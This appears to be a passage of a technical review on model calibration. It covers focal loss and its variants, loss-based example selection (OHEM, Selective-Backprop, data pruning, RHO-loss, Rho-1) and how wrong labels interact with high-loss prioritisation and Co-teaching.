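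With more than two classes, a single temperature may not be enough to correct the probabilities from focal loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial three-class problem with known probabilities. Cross-entropy recovered those probabilities, but focal loss with γ = 1 or 5 underestimated the probability of the most likely class. Temperature scaling reduced the error but left much of it, while the exact conversion removed almost all of it.

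Focal loss can also overstate confidence when there are many possible answers. For γ = 2, their theorem implies that the minimiser overstates the leading answer's probability when its estimate is below about 0.10 and understates it when its estimate is above about 0.30. Between those values, the direction of the error depends on how the remaining probability is spread. An image classifier rarely gives its top class a probability below 0.10, but a language model choosing the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands sometimes does. The entropy bound suggests only that focal loss lowers confidence, so it misses this case.

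### How overfitting hides the bias

A network trained for hundreds of epochs on fixed labels does not reach the probabilities in that table. Fitting every training label makes it overconfident on new images, while focal loss pushes it towards underconfidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues conclude that focal loss works well at values of γ where the two errors cancel.

If that is right, the best γ should rise with the network's capacity to overfit, and they found that it did. On CIFAR-10, an 8-layer network had its lowest ECE at γ = 0, a 20-layer network at γ = 1 and a 110-layer network at γ = 2. When they gave the 110-layer network only a tenth of the training images, the best value rose to 3. Focal loss did no better than cross-entropy on SVHN, a larger set of photographs of house numbers, and on most of the 30 other datasets they tried.

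The exact conversion improved ECE substantially on SVHN, which has enough data for networks to come close to minimising the loss. On CIFAR-10 it made ECE worse, because it corrected for underconfidence that overfitting had already cancelled. When focal loss was combined with label smoothing, which softens the one-and-zero targets and curbs overfitting, a larger γ always worsened calibration.

The same account fits the SST failure. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 350 epochs, but they trained the sentiment model for only 25 and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out data. A model that exactly minimised focal loss with γ = 3 would need a temperature of about 0.28, so the fitted 0.5 suggests that some overfitting remained, but far too little to offset the flattening. Timing within a run matters too. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) tracked ECE while training a ResNet-50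 on CIFAR-10 and found that focal loss tended to give worse calibration than cross-entropy for the first 150 epochs. It did better only later, when the cross-entropy network had begun to overfit.

### Variants that address particular faults

Ordinary focal loss depends only on p, the probability of the labelled answer. If p is 0.5, the loss is the same whether one rival has 0.49 or nine rivals share the rest equally. Dual focal loss, which Tao and colleagues propose to reduce underconfidence, replaces focal loss's factor of (1 − p)^γ with (1 − p + r)^γ, where r is the largest probability below p. With γ = 2, the new factor is 0.98 when there is one close rival and 0.31 when there are nine weak ones. Training therefore keeps pushing close candidates apart, but pushes less when the labelled answer is well ahead. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, ECE before temperature scaling was 1.1 per cent,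 against 4.5 for Mukhoti and colleagues' schedule, and the fitted temperature was 1.0 in every combination Tao and colleagues tried. They used a single random seed, so small differences between methods in their tables mean little.

A fixed γ keeps flattening the model's predictions even after the model has become underconfident. AdaFocal addresses this by adjusting γ during training according to whether the model is currently overconfident or underconfident on held-back data. In Tao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-110, AdaFocal reached an ECE of 1.4 per cent, against 2.9 per cent for dual focal loss and 8.6 per cent for the schedule. Combining AdaFocal with dual focal loss reduced it to 1.1 per cent. Because AdaFocal uses the held-back data to adjust γ, a fair final test needs separate data.

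Unlike focal loss, inverse focal loss gives more weight to examples that are already easy for the model. The rationale is that focal loss compresses confidence into a narrow range, which discards information about which examples are hard that later recalibration could have used. However, inverse focal loss increases overconfidence before recalibration. Tao and colleagues measured an ECE of 17.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, slightly worse than cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced it to 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for ordinary focal loss. Inverse focal loss had the best result after scaling in only one of their ten combinations.

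### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Lower ECE is less useful if a model's confidence becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested focal loss on four types of image network, each trained three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on CIFAR-100. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, focal loss cut ECE from 4.1 to 1.6 per cent and AUROC stayed at 0.91. In the other seven combinations of network and dataset, AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.014. Some of the drops on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the variation between runs, but those on CIFAR-100 are more consistent.

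On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.848. The error rate among the answers that remain after withholding the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off, rose from 9.8 to 11.1 per cent. More than half of that rise remained after Zhu and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

Their explanation is that focal loss, like several other remedies for overconfidence, lowers confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones, so the confidence scores of the two groups overlap more. They demonstrated this overlap for label smoothing, which lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.91 to 0.82, a much larger drop than focal loss caused. Temperature scaling barely changed AUROC, so it could not reverse the drop.

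Calibration and ranking can improve together, though. Zhu and colleagues sought flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. They did this by combining two existing techniques, averaging the weights from several points in training and training against small disturbances to the weights. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938 and ECE fell to 0.5 per cent, both better than with focal loss.

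The ranking did improve when Mukhoti and colleagues used entropy to distinguish CIFAR-10 test photographs from images of house numbers, which their networks had never seen in training. With their schedule, AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.908 for one network and from 0.968 to 0.983 for another. A model can therefore get better at flagging unfamiliar inputs while getting slightly worse at flagging its own mistakes on familiar ones.

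### A language model trained on its own answers

The most recent evidence points to better ranking. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia and search questions, fine-tuned it on those answers for two epochs, and repeated the cycle five times. They then tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions, measuring its confidence from the probabilities it gave the option letters. They used three random seeds for each main comparison.

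The starting model was right 57 per cent of the time, with a mean confidence of 96 per cent, so any method that made it less confident would have lowered its ECE, even if the model was worse calibrated after temperature scaling. To avoid this, Sumit and colleagues fitted a temperature to the starting model, applied the same temperature after the fifth round, and measured mean confidence minus accuracy, which they call drift.

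| After five rounds | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.567 | 0.704 | 0.800 | +0.049 |
| Focal loss | 0.565 | 0.742 | 0.908 | −0.132 |

For comparison, the starting model had an AUROC of 0.711, and its most confident fifth of answers were 87 per cent accurate. Focal loss improved the ranking but left the model badly underconfident. A single run with γ = 3 was even more underconfident, at −0.200, with almost the same AUROC and slightly lower accuracy. Without the calibrated starting point, the main result would have looked like a success, because raw ECE fell by 3.4 percentage points. Rescaling without labels removed most of the underconfidence and kept the better ranking.

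The theory predicts this underconfidence for data whose outcomes vary. Cross-entropy training on exact samples of a model's own output should not change the model on average, because the samples already match its probabilities. Focal loss gives extra weight to the less likely tokens in those samples, so it flattens the distribution even when there is nothing new to learn.

The gain in ranking is harder to interpret because training on a random half of the answers, also for two epochs, raised AUROC to 0.721 with cross-entropy alone, and three seeds were too few to show that focal loss did better. Part of focal loss's benefit may come from the model learning less from its own mistakes. Sumit and colleagues' model also already had most of its knowledge before this training, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on human labels, so their image results are the better guide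 for ordinary classifiers. Neither study shows how focal loss affects ranking when a language model is fine-tuned on correct answers written by people.

### Training a separate model to judge confidence

Focal loss can also be used to train a second model that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) used BERT, a much smaller language model, to take in the question and answer and output the probability that the answer is correct. They tested this with 12 language models, four question sets and four prompt styles. One version, Calib-1, evaluates a single language model, while another, Calib-n, uses the answers of several at once.

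Focal loss with γ = 2 won more of these comparisons than cross-entropy or a loss designed to improve ranking, except with Calib-n on the larger language models, where cross-entropy won more often. But the margins were small. For one 27-billion-parameter model on one question set, focal loss lowered Calib-1's ECE from 6.6 to 3.8 per cent with one prompt style and raised it from 4.6 to 5.1 per cent with another. The Brier score changed by no more than 0.005 with any of the four prompts.

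Judges trained with either loss were far better calibrated than the language model's own stated confidence, which had an ECE of 51 per cent. Using a separate judge evidently mattered more than the loss used to train it. Since the language models did not change, Xia and colleagues' results give no evidence that training a language model with focal loss makes its own reports of confidence more honest.

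### Choosing γ and recognising too much

It makes sense to train with cross-entropy (γ = 0) and apply temperature scaling first, as a baseline. A fitted temperature well above 1 indicates overconfidence that focal loss could offset, but it doesn't show how high γ should be. The cross-entropy model needed a temperature of 1.8 on SST, where γ = 3 overcorrected badly, and only 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, where γ = 3 had the lowest ECE of the fixed values. Engineers therefore have to try several values, such as 1, 2 and 3, since most published optima lie in that range. γ = 0 is more likely to be the best choice if the model is small, data is plentiful or training makes a single pass through the data.

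The comparison should use temperature-scaled models and measure cross-entropy and AUROC on held-out data as well as ECE. The temperature should be chosen to minimise cross-entropy, not focal loss. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues fitted it with focal loss, ECE was worse than with no scaling, because the fit moved the model's outputs closer to the flattened probabilities that minimise focal loss.

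If γ is too high, focal loss makes a model underconfident, meaning that its mean confidence is below its accuracy or, equivalently, that its fitted temperature is below 1. ECE before temperature scaling doesn't reliably reveal this, because it falls and then rises as γ increases, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. The Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 was already underconfident at γ = 3, with a temperature of 0.9, although its ECE was still about half that of cross-entropy. Accuracy can fall before a model becomes underconfident. On 20 Newsgroups, the error rate rose from 26.7 per cent at γ = 0 to 29.3 per cent at γ = 3, while ECE halved and the model remained overconfident.

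If only the average confidence is too low, a temperature below 1 will usually correct it without retraining. The exact conversion needs no extra data, but it assumes the model has reached the minimum of the loss, so it also needs checking on held-out examples. If accuracy or AUROC has fallen, rescaling will not restore it, and the model needs retraining with a smaller γ or with cross-entropy.

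## Selecting or mining hard examples in supervised training

Focal loss trains on every example but gives easy ones less weight, whereas selection methods drop examples from an update or from the whole run. Dropping examples saves computation, but the model loses whatever it would have learned from them. The papers that introduced the main methods evaluated them on accuracy and speed, so their effect on confidence has to be inferred from theory and a few later experiments.

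### Keeping the highest losses in each batch

Shrivastava and colleagues recount how developers of face detectors mined hard examples in the mid-1990s, long before deep learning. The developers ran the current detector over background images, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again. The detector stayed frozen during each search. Pausing training this way would be too slow for deep networks that need hundreds of thousands of small updates. Online hard example mining freezes the network only while selecting regions for a single update. It computes the visual features of each photograph once and reuses them to score every candidate region. To choose the 128 regions it trains on, it takes the one with the highest loss, discards any lower-loss region that overlaps it heavily, and repeats. Overlapping regions tend to have similar losses, so without this step one mistake could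 count several times.

Mining hard examples raised mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard detection test, from 67.2 to 69.9 per cent. This metric is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Training on 2,048 regions per update without mining reached 68.7 per cent, so part of the gain came from using more regions. Shrivastava and colleagues did not measure calibration.

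Selective-Backprop is gentler, because it draws examples at random with a probability that rises with their loss. Jiang and colleagues did not report ECE either, but after ten epochs they recorded the probability their network assigned to the correct class of each test image. These probabilities were higher than under ordinary training for the hardest images and lower for the easier ones, which resembles the flattening that theory predicts for label-dependent priority. But accuracy on the hard images also rose, from 3 to 29 per cent around the 20th percentile, so better learning explains some of the change.

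A strict cut-off can flatten probabilities severely. Suppose a batch holds 100 similar inputs, 80 labelled A and 20 labelled B, and training keeps the 50 with the highest loss. A model that favours A has a higher loss on the B examples, so training keeps all 20 B examples and only 30 A examples. The model then learns a probability of 0.6 for A instead of 0.8. If training keeps only 30 examples, 20 are B and 10 are A, which moves the model towards B. Once it favours B, the A examples have the higher loss and training moves it back, so the probability hovers around 0.5. This applies to fresh data with varying labels, not to a network that memorises every label.

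### Pruning the dataset by early errors

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, scored examples early in training and permanently discarded the easy ones. Their main score, EL2N, is the square root of the summed squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, it is 0.14 when the label has a probability of 0.9 and 1.27 when the label has a probability of 0.1. They trained ten networks for a few epochs, averaged each example's score over the ten, and then trained a network from scratch on the highest-scoring examples.

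They could drop half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improve accuracy, and could drop a quarter of CIFAR-100 with little or no loss. Under extreme pruning, accuracy fell sharply. Paul and colleagues suspect that the hardest examples alone leave out whole groups of images that appear in the test set. At these levels the best subset also left out the very highest scores, even when the labels were clean. (An earlier version of the paper reported that a related score worked before any training at all. The authors withdrew that result after another researcher traced it to a software bug.)

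One-off pruning cannot correct itself as online selection does. In the example with 80 A labels and 20 B labels, keeping the 30 highest scores leaves 20 B and 10 A, and the other 70 A examples are never used again. A model trained on that subset would give A a probability of one third and wrongly choose B. Conflicting labels like these are probably rare in CIFAR-10, where most photographs have one clearly right label, but they are normal in text, where many words can follow the same sentence.

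### Subtracting a reference model's loss

A high loss can mean that the model has not yet learned something useful, that the label is wrong or unpredictable, or that the input is an oddity unlikely to recur. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tried to isolate the useful examples with a second model. Their method, RHO-loss, has four steps:

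1. Train a small reference model on data held back from the main training set.
2. Compute and store the reference model's loss on every training example. This is the irreducible loss, an estimate of what remains after learning the general pattern.
3. At each update, draw a large random batch and subtract the stored loss from the current model's loss on each example. The difference is the reducible loss.
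4. Train on the tenth of the batch with the highest reducible loss.

By Bayes' rule, learning one example would lower the loss on held-out data by the current loss on that example minus the loss it would have if the model had also learned the held-out data. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation, so the method uses a fixed, small reference model. In a test on handwritten digits, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from an approximation that requires far more computation.

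Here is an invented batch of five photographs for a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Both probabilities are for the recorded label.

| Photograph | Current model | Reference model | Raw loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, already learned | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Cat partly behind a chair | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Dog in an unusual pose | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
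| Cartoon of a cat | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Clear cat labelled "dog" | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.51 | 3.22 | 0.29 |

If training keeps two images, it will keep the mislabelled one and the cartoon when selecting by raw loss, but the dog in an unusual pose and the half-hidden cat when selecting by reducible loss. The reference model shows that the dog and cat images are learnable.

Mindermann and colleagues found that final accuracy differed greatly between selection methods. On CIFAR-100, trained on half the usual images, selection by raw loss reached 42 per cent, uniform sampling 54 and RHO-loss 61. On CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs, raw loss reached 36 per cent, uniform sampling 80 and RHO-loss 83. Raw loss beat uniform sampling on CIFAR-10, by 90 per cent to 87, but RHO-loss reached 91. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web photographs with many wrong labels, RHO-loss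 took two epochs to match the best accuracy that uniform sampling reached in fifty.

They did not report calibration, but the formula suggests that when labels vary, the model's confidence should settle near the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives label A a probability of 0.8. If the current model gives it 0.9, the reducible loss is −0.12 for examples labelled A and 0.69 for those labelled B, so training favours B and the probability of A falls towards 0.8. If the current model gives A 0.6, the values are 0.29 and −0.69, so training favours A and its probability rises towards 0.8.

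Selection by raw loss pulls confidence towards 0.5, while selection by reducible loss pulls it towards the reference model's confidence, whether or not that is well calibrated. A reference model that gave 0.95 to answers that are right 80 per cent of the time would pass on its overconfidence. Mindermann and colleagues kept the version of the reference model with the lowest validation loss rather than the highest accuracy, which should help because cross-entropy, unlike accuracy, penalises miscalibration. No study appears to have tested this prediction directly, and memorisation could override the predicted effect.

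Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to single tokens in *Rho-1*. They first tracked token losses while they continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical web pages. Loss stayed low for about 51 per cent of tokens and fell clearly for only 26 per cent. It stayed high for another 11 per cent, probably because those tokens were inherently unpredictable, and rose for 12 per cent.

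They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text and ranked each batch's tokens by excess loss, the current model's loss minus the reference model's. The 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on the top 60 per cent of tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model on the top 70 per cent. The other tokens stayed in the text as context but did not contribute to the training loss. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics and science tests was 38.1 per cent for the smaller model, compared with 21.6 per cent after ordinary training on the same text, and 66.2 per cent for the larger model, compared with 55.8 per cent.

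These are measures of skill, not calibration. The reference model was trained for three epochs on a small, curated collection, so selection pulls token probabilities towards that collection and away from ordinary web text. A model could become better at mathematics and less well calibrated on everything else. *No Train No Gain* (2023) also tests batch selection for language models, including Selective-Backprop, but as a way to train faster. No one appears to have measured calibration after loss-based selection in language-model pretraining.

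### Calibration after training on uncertain examples

The most direct measurement comes from image classifiers. In *Can Calibration Improve Sample Prioritization?*, Tata, Gudur and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, for 200 epochs. After ten epochs on all the data, each epoch used only the images on which the network's predictions had the highest entropy. In one variant, they instead used a larger, already well-calibrated network to select the images. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results, with ECE and accuracy in per cent.

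| Images used per epoch | Cross-entropy: ECE (accuracy) | Focal loss: ECE (accuracy) | Cross-entropy, images chosen by larger network: ECE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.4 (77.5) | 3.6 (78.6) | n/a |
| 30% | 10.8 (73.1) | 1.7 (71.9) | 9.4 (75.4) |
| 20% | 13.2 (71.5) | 3.3 (70.6) | 9.4 (75.0) |
| 10% | 14.5 (69.7) | 1.8 (65.8) | 9.3 (71.1) |

With cross-entropy, expected calibration error (ECE) nearly tripled as the subset shrank. Focal loss kept ECE low but lost more accuracy than cross-entropy. Tata and colleagues also tuned γ separately for each subset size, which favours focal loss. On CIFAR-10, ECE with cross-entropy did not rise steadily. It was 4.1 per cent with all the images and 5.3, 4.0 and 5.2 per cent with the three subsets.

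Entropy depends only on the input, so these results do not test selection by loss, and the flattening of ideal probabilities cannot explain them. Overfitting is the more likely cause, because focal loss, which reduces overconfidence, removed most of the error. The network also trained on less varied data than the subset sizes suggest, because selection by entropy picked many of the same images in consecutive epochs. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing training subsets, warns that selecting the hardest examples first can make the effective number of examples much smaller than the subset.

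Tata and colleagues did not report the ECE of a random subset of equal size, so having less data may explain part of the rise. The choice of images also seems to matter. With 10 per cent of the images per epoch, ECE was 14.5 when the network chose its own images and 9.3 when the larger network chose them, though the paper gives no variation between runs.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) compares two ways of choosing images to label in a related setting, active learning, where training starts with few labels and more are added repeatedly. One method labels the images on which the network is least confident, and the other labels the same number at random. The table shows results at the end of the run, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

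| Dataset | Random: ECE | Random: error rate | Least confident: ECE | Least confident: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| SVHN | 10.3 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20.0 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.7 | 36.2 | 27.8 | 33.9 |

Choosing uncertain images did not harm calibration here, although the differences on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small compared with the variation between runs. In every case ECE is not far below the error rate, which is the limit that overconfident networks approach, so most of the improvement in ECE comes from fewer mistakes rather than lower confidence. A quarter of the way through, when the networks had fewer labels, choosing the least-confident images gave a slightly higher ECE than random selection on three of the four datasets.

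Bui and colleagues also propose a rule that targets calibration. It estimates the calibration error on each unlabelled image from labelled images with similar predicted probabilities, then requests labels for the images with the largest estimated error. This gave the lowest ECE on all four datasets, but the network was still badly overconfident on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 26.1 per cent.

*Operon-S1* is the newest evidence on selecting examples by loss. Its developers trained each new version on loss-weighted examples and a control on an equal number of random ones. They deploy a new version only if its expected calibration error before temperature scaling is at most 0.10 on every question that simple rules do not already answer almost perfectly. The first trained version's error was at most 0.08. When the developers reordered the answer options, a later version changed 5.6 per cent of its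 answers, compared with 11.3 per cent for the control trained on random examples.

That shows loss-weighted sampling can coexist with acceptable calibration, but not that it improves calibration, because the entry test compares the two models only on accuracy. The task was also favourable. Its training labels came from construction, automatic checks or running code, so they rarely conflicted, and flattening occurs only when labels vary.

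### Penalising confidence on difficult examples

The methods so far push a model to fit difficult examples harder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, argue that forcing full confidence on an ambiguous image causes memorisation and overconfidence. They keep every example and train with the loss

−ln p − α · s · H

where p is the probability of the label, H is the entropy of the prediction, s is the example's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the overall strength. Subtracting entropy rewards the network for spreading its probability, and the reward is greatest on difficult examples.

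The method measures difficulty once, before training, using CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. An image counts as difficult if its CLIP features are far from the average for its labelled class, relative to their distance from the average for all images. Mislabelled and corrupted images therefore count as difficult.

Unlike cross-entropy and focal loss, this loss does not reward certainty on every example. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.2, the loss on the hardest example is lowest when the model assigns the label a probability of about 0.66. For an example with a difficulty of 0.1, that probability is almost 1. If every example received the full penalty, the target would be about 0.66 even for the easiest example.

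The ImageNet results fit that calculation. With α = 0.2, ECE was 15.2 per cent with a uniform penalty and 1.6 per cent with the difficulty-based one. That comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a much weaker uniform penalty gave an ECE of 3.3 per cent, but the difficulty-based penalty was also far less sensitive to the choice of α. The next table compares the difficulty-based penalty with other losses, using the settings Cui and colleagues chose for each. All figures are percentages for a ResNet-34, averaged over five runs.

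| Loss | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.3 | 76.8 | 5.3 | 73.6 |
| Focal loss | 4.1 | 76.7 | 4.9 | 72.8 |
| Uniform entropy penalty | 4.1 | 77.3 | 3.7 | 73.7 |
| Difficulty-based penalty | 3.4 | 78.6 | 1.6 | 74.1 |

The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones also rose, from 0.863 to 0.875 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.860 to 0.865 on ImageNet, while focal loss lowered it slightly on both. Cui and colleagues also tried using each example's training loss to measure difficulty. This worked less well than CLIP but still gave a lower ECE than the uniform penalty. High loss, which some methods use to select examples for extra training, can thus also be used to discourage overconfidence on those examples.

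*Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration* (2023) applies a similar idea to models that output sequences. It moves some of the target probability from the labelled sequence to similar ones, and moves more for examples that are hard for the model. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) reverses the selection rule Tata and colleagues tested by dropping the examples on which the network is least confident. Its hypothesis is that these examples prevent the network from being both confident and calibrated.

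### Which rule suits which purpose

Online hard example mining suits detectors trained on photographs that each contain thousands of easy background regions. It removed the need to set the ratio of objects to background by hand, but it lengthened each update from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds on Shrivastava and colleagues' larger network. Many uses of a detector depend only on how its detections are ranked, so miscalibration may be tolerable.

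Selective-Backprop makes sense when training time is short and the labels are mostly right. Because it selects examples at random, nearly every example has some chance of selection, so importance weights can still be used, although the lowest-loss examples would need very large weights. Stronger selection reduces accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues used a quarter of the examples, their final error on CIFAR-100 was 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Given enough time, ordinary training reached the lower error.

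Pruning by early errors is useful when many models will train on the same data, because Paul and colleagues' scores carried over from one network design to another. Moderate pruning is safer than extreme pruning, and any temperature should be fitted on unpruned data.

RHO-loss has the strongest case when data are plentiful and noisy. In tests by Mindermann and colleagues, one small reference model sped up training for seven network designs, so the compute used to train it can be spread across several models. RHO-loss is also the only one of these selection rules that pushes the model's confidence toward a sensible target, provided someone checks the reference model's calibration first.

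The difficulty-based penalty uses every example, so it doesn't save training time, but it is the better choice when the goal is reliable confidence and a suitable pretrained model exists. CLIP, for instance, lacks the information about chest X-rays needed to identify the difficult ones, so Cui and colleagues recommend a medical version.

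## Checking for wrong labels before giving priority to high loss

Prioritising high-loss examples makes sense only if the model can learn something useful from them. It can't learn anything useful from wrong labels, but these tend to have a high loss because a model that has learned the general pattern gives them a low probability. As the model improves, the rule selects wrong labels more reliably, so the model trains on them more.

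### Three causes of high loss

Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits gives the recorded label a probability of 0.2 on each of three images: a correctly labelled 7 in an unusual style, a stroke labelled 7 that half of all readers would call a 1, and a clear 3 that someone recorded as an 8. The loss is 1.61 every time, so cross-entropy pushes equally hard on all three labels. A good model would give those labels probabilities of about 1, 0.5 and 0. The push therefore helps with the unusual 7, helps with the ambiguous stroke only until the probability reaches 0.5, and does harm with the 3. (Text has its own versions of the problem, such as true facts that a language model doesn't know and preference labels that annotators dispute.)

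Wrong labels also make up a larger share of the high-loss examples than of the whole dataset. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples, or 5 per cent, have wrong labels. If 450 of those 500 are among the 2,000 examples with the highest loss, then 22.5 per cent of those 2,000 have wrong labels, compared with about 0.6 per cent of the other 8,000. If all 450 are in the top 1,000, a stricter rule that trains only on the top 1,000 would raise the share to 45 per cent.

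These shares understate the influence of wrong labels, because the push on a label grows as its probability falls. Suppose the model gives the 450 wrong labels an average probability of 0.05 and the 1,550 correct ones 0.6. The pushes then sum to 428 for the wrong labels and 620 for the correct ones, so the wrong labels account for 41 per cent of the total.

### From boosting to memorisation

Researchers met this problem before deep learning, in boosting. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, gives each new one more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) compared boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and doesn't favour hard examples. Boosting was more accurate when few or no labels were wrong,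 but bagging was much better when many were. A likely reason, given by Opitz (1999), is that later classifiers in boosting concentrate on examples that get few correct votes, and in noisy data some of those examples would mislead the combined classifier.

Large neural networks can fit wrong labels completely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. One network still matched 100 per cent of the training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95 per cent of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A penalty on large parameters stopped one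 type of network from fitting random labels but not the others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same result and examines why networks that can fit pure noise still generalise well from real data.

Neural networks tend to learn the patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. Of the regularisers the team tried, dropout was the most effective at slowing memorisation without reducing accuracy on real data. In *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020) found the same rise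 and fall in accuracy with several network designs, optimisers and learning rates.

Loss is a good guide to wrong labels only for part of a training run. At the start it is high for nearly every example, and by the end it may be close to zero even for mislabelled ones. In between, the network has learned the main patterns and mislabelled examples have higher loss than most others, so a rule that prioritises high loss favours them most.

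### Co-teaching and the opposite policy

If wrong labels have a high loss, training can instead keep the examples with a low loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, did this with two networks of the same design that started from different random parameters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in the same batch.
2. Each network selects a fraction R of the batch, taking the examples with the lowest loss.
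3. Each network updates its parameters using the examples that the other one selected.

R starts at 1, because the networks have not yet memorised anything, and falls in equal steps over ten epochs to one minus the estimated share of wrong labels. With a batch of 128 and 45 per cent wrong labels, each network trains on all 128 examples at first, about 99 after five epochs and 70 from the tenth epoch on. Swapping the selections matters because a network that trains on the examples it selected tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

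The table gives Han and colleagues' test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. The version of MentorNet they used also keeps low-loss examples, but selects them with only one network. "Random" errors are spread evenly over the other classes, while "paired" errors always replace a given class with the same wrong one.

| Data | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
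|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% random | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% random | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% paired | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% random | 47.6 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% random | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45% paired | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

The comparison favours Co-teaching in two ways. Han and colleagues gave it the true share of wrong labels, and they measured ordinary training after it had memorised the errors, although stopping earlier would have given higher accuracy. With 20 per cent random errors, a method that estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class did better than Co-teaching on both datasets.

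Accuracy depends heavily on how many examples are discarded. On MNIST with 45 per cent paired errors, Co-teaching reached 87.6 per cent accuracy when it dropped 45 per cent of each batch, 97.9 per cent when it dropped 56 per cent, and 69.5 per cent when it dropped 68 per cent. MNIST has thousands of similar examples of every digit, so dropping moderately more examples than are mislabelled does little harm there, but the same excess could remove most of a small class.

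Han and colleagues did not measure calibration, but the likely effect on confidence depends on why the labels conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 similar inputs have label A and 20 have label B, and training keeps the 80 with the lowest loss. A model that favours A then sees only A and learns a probability near 1. If the B labels were errors, that is the right answer. If the inputs are truly ambiguous, the model becomes overconfident by 0.2. (Selection by reducible loss avoids both extremes to the extent that its reference model is reliable.)

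### Wrong labels with a low loss

Low-loss selection assumes that networks learn wrong labels late. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* that this assumption fails when most of the errors in a class come from one other class. The mislabelled images resemble each other, so the network learns them as quickly as it would learn a real pattern, and low-loss selection keeps many of them. This helps explain why MentorNet did so much worse on CIFAR-10 with paired errors than with random ones.

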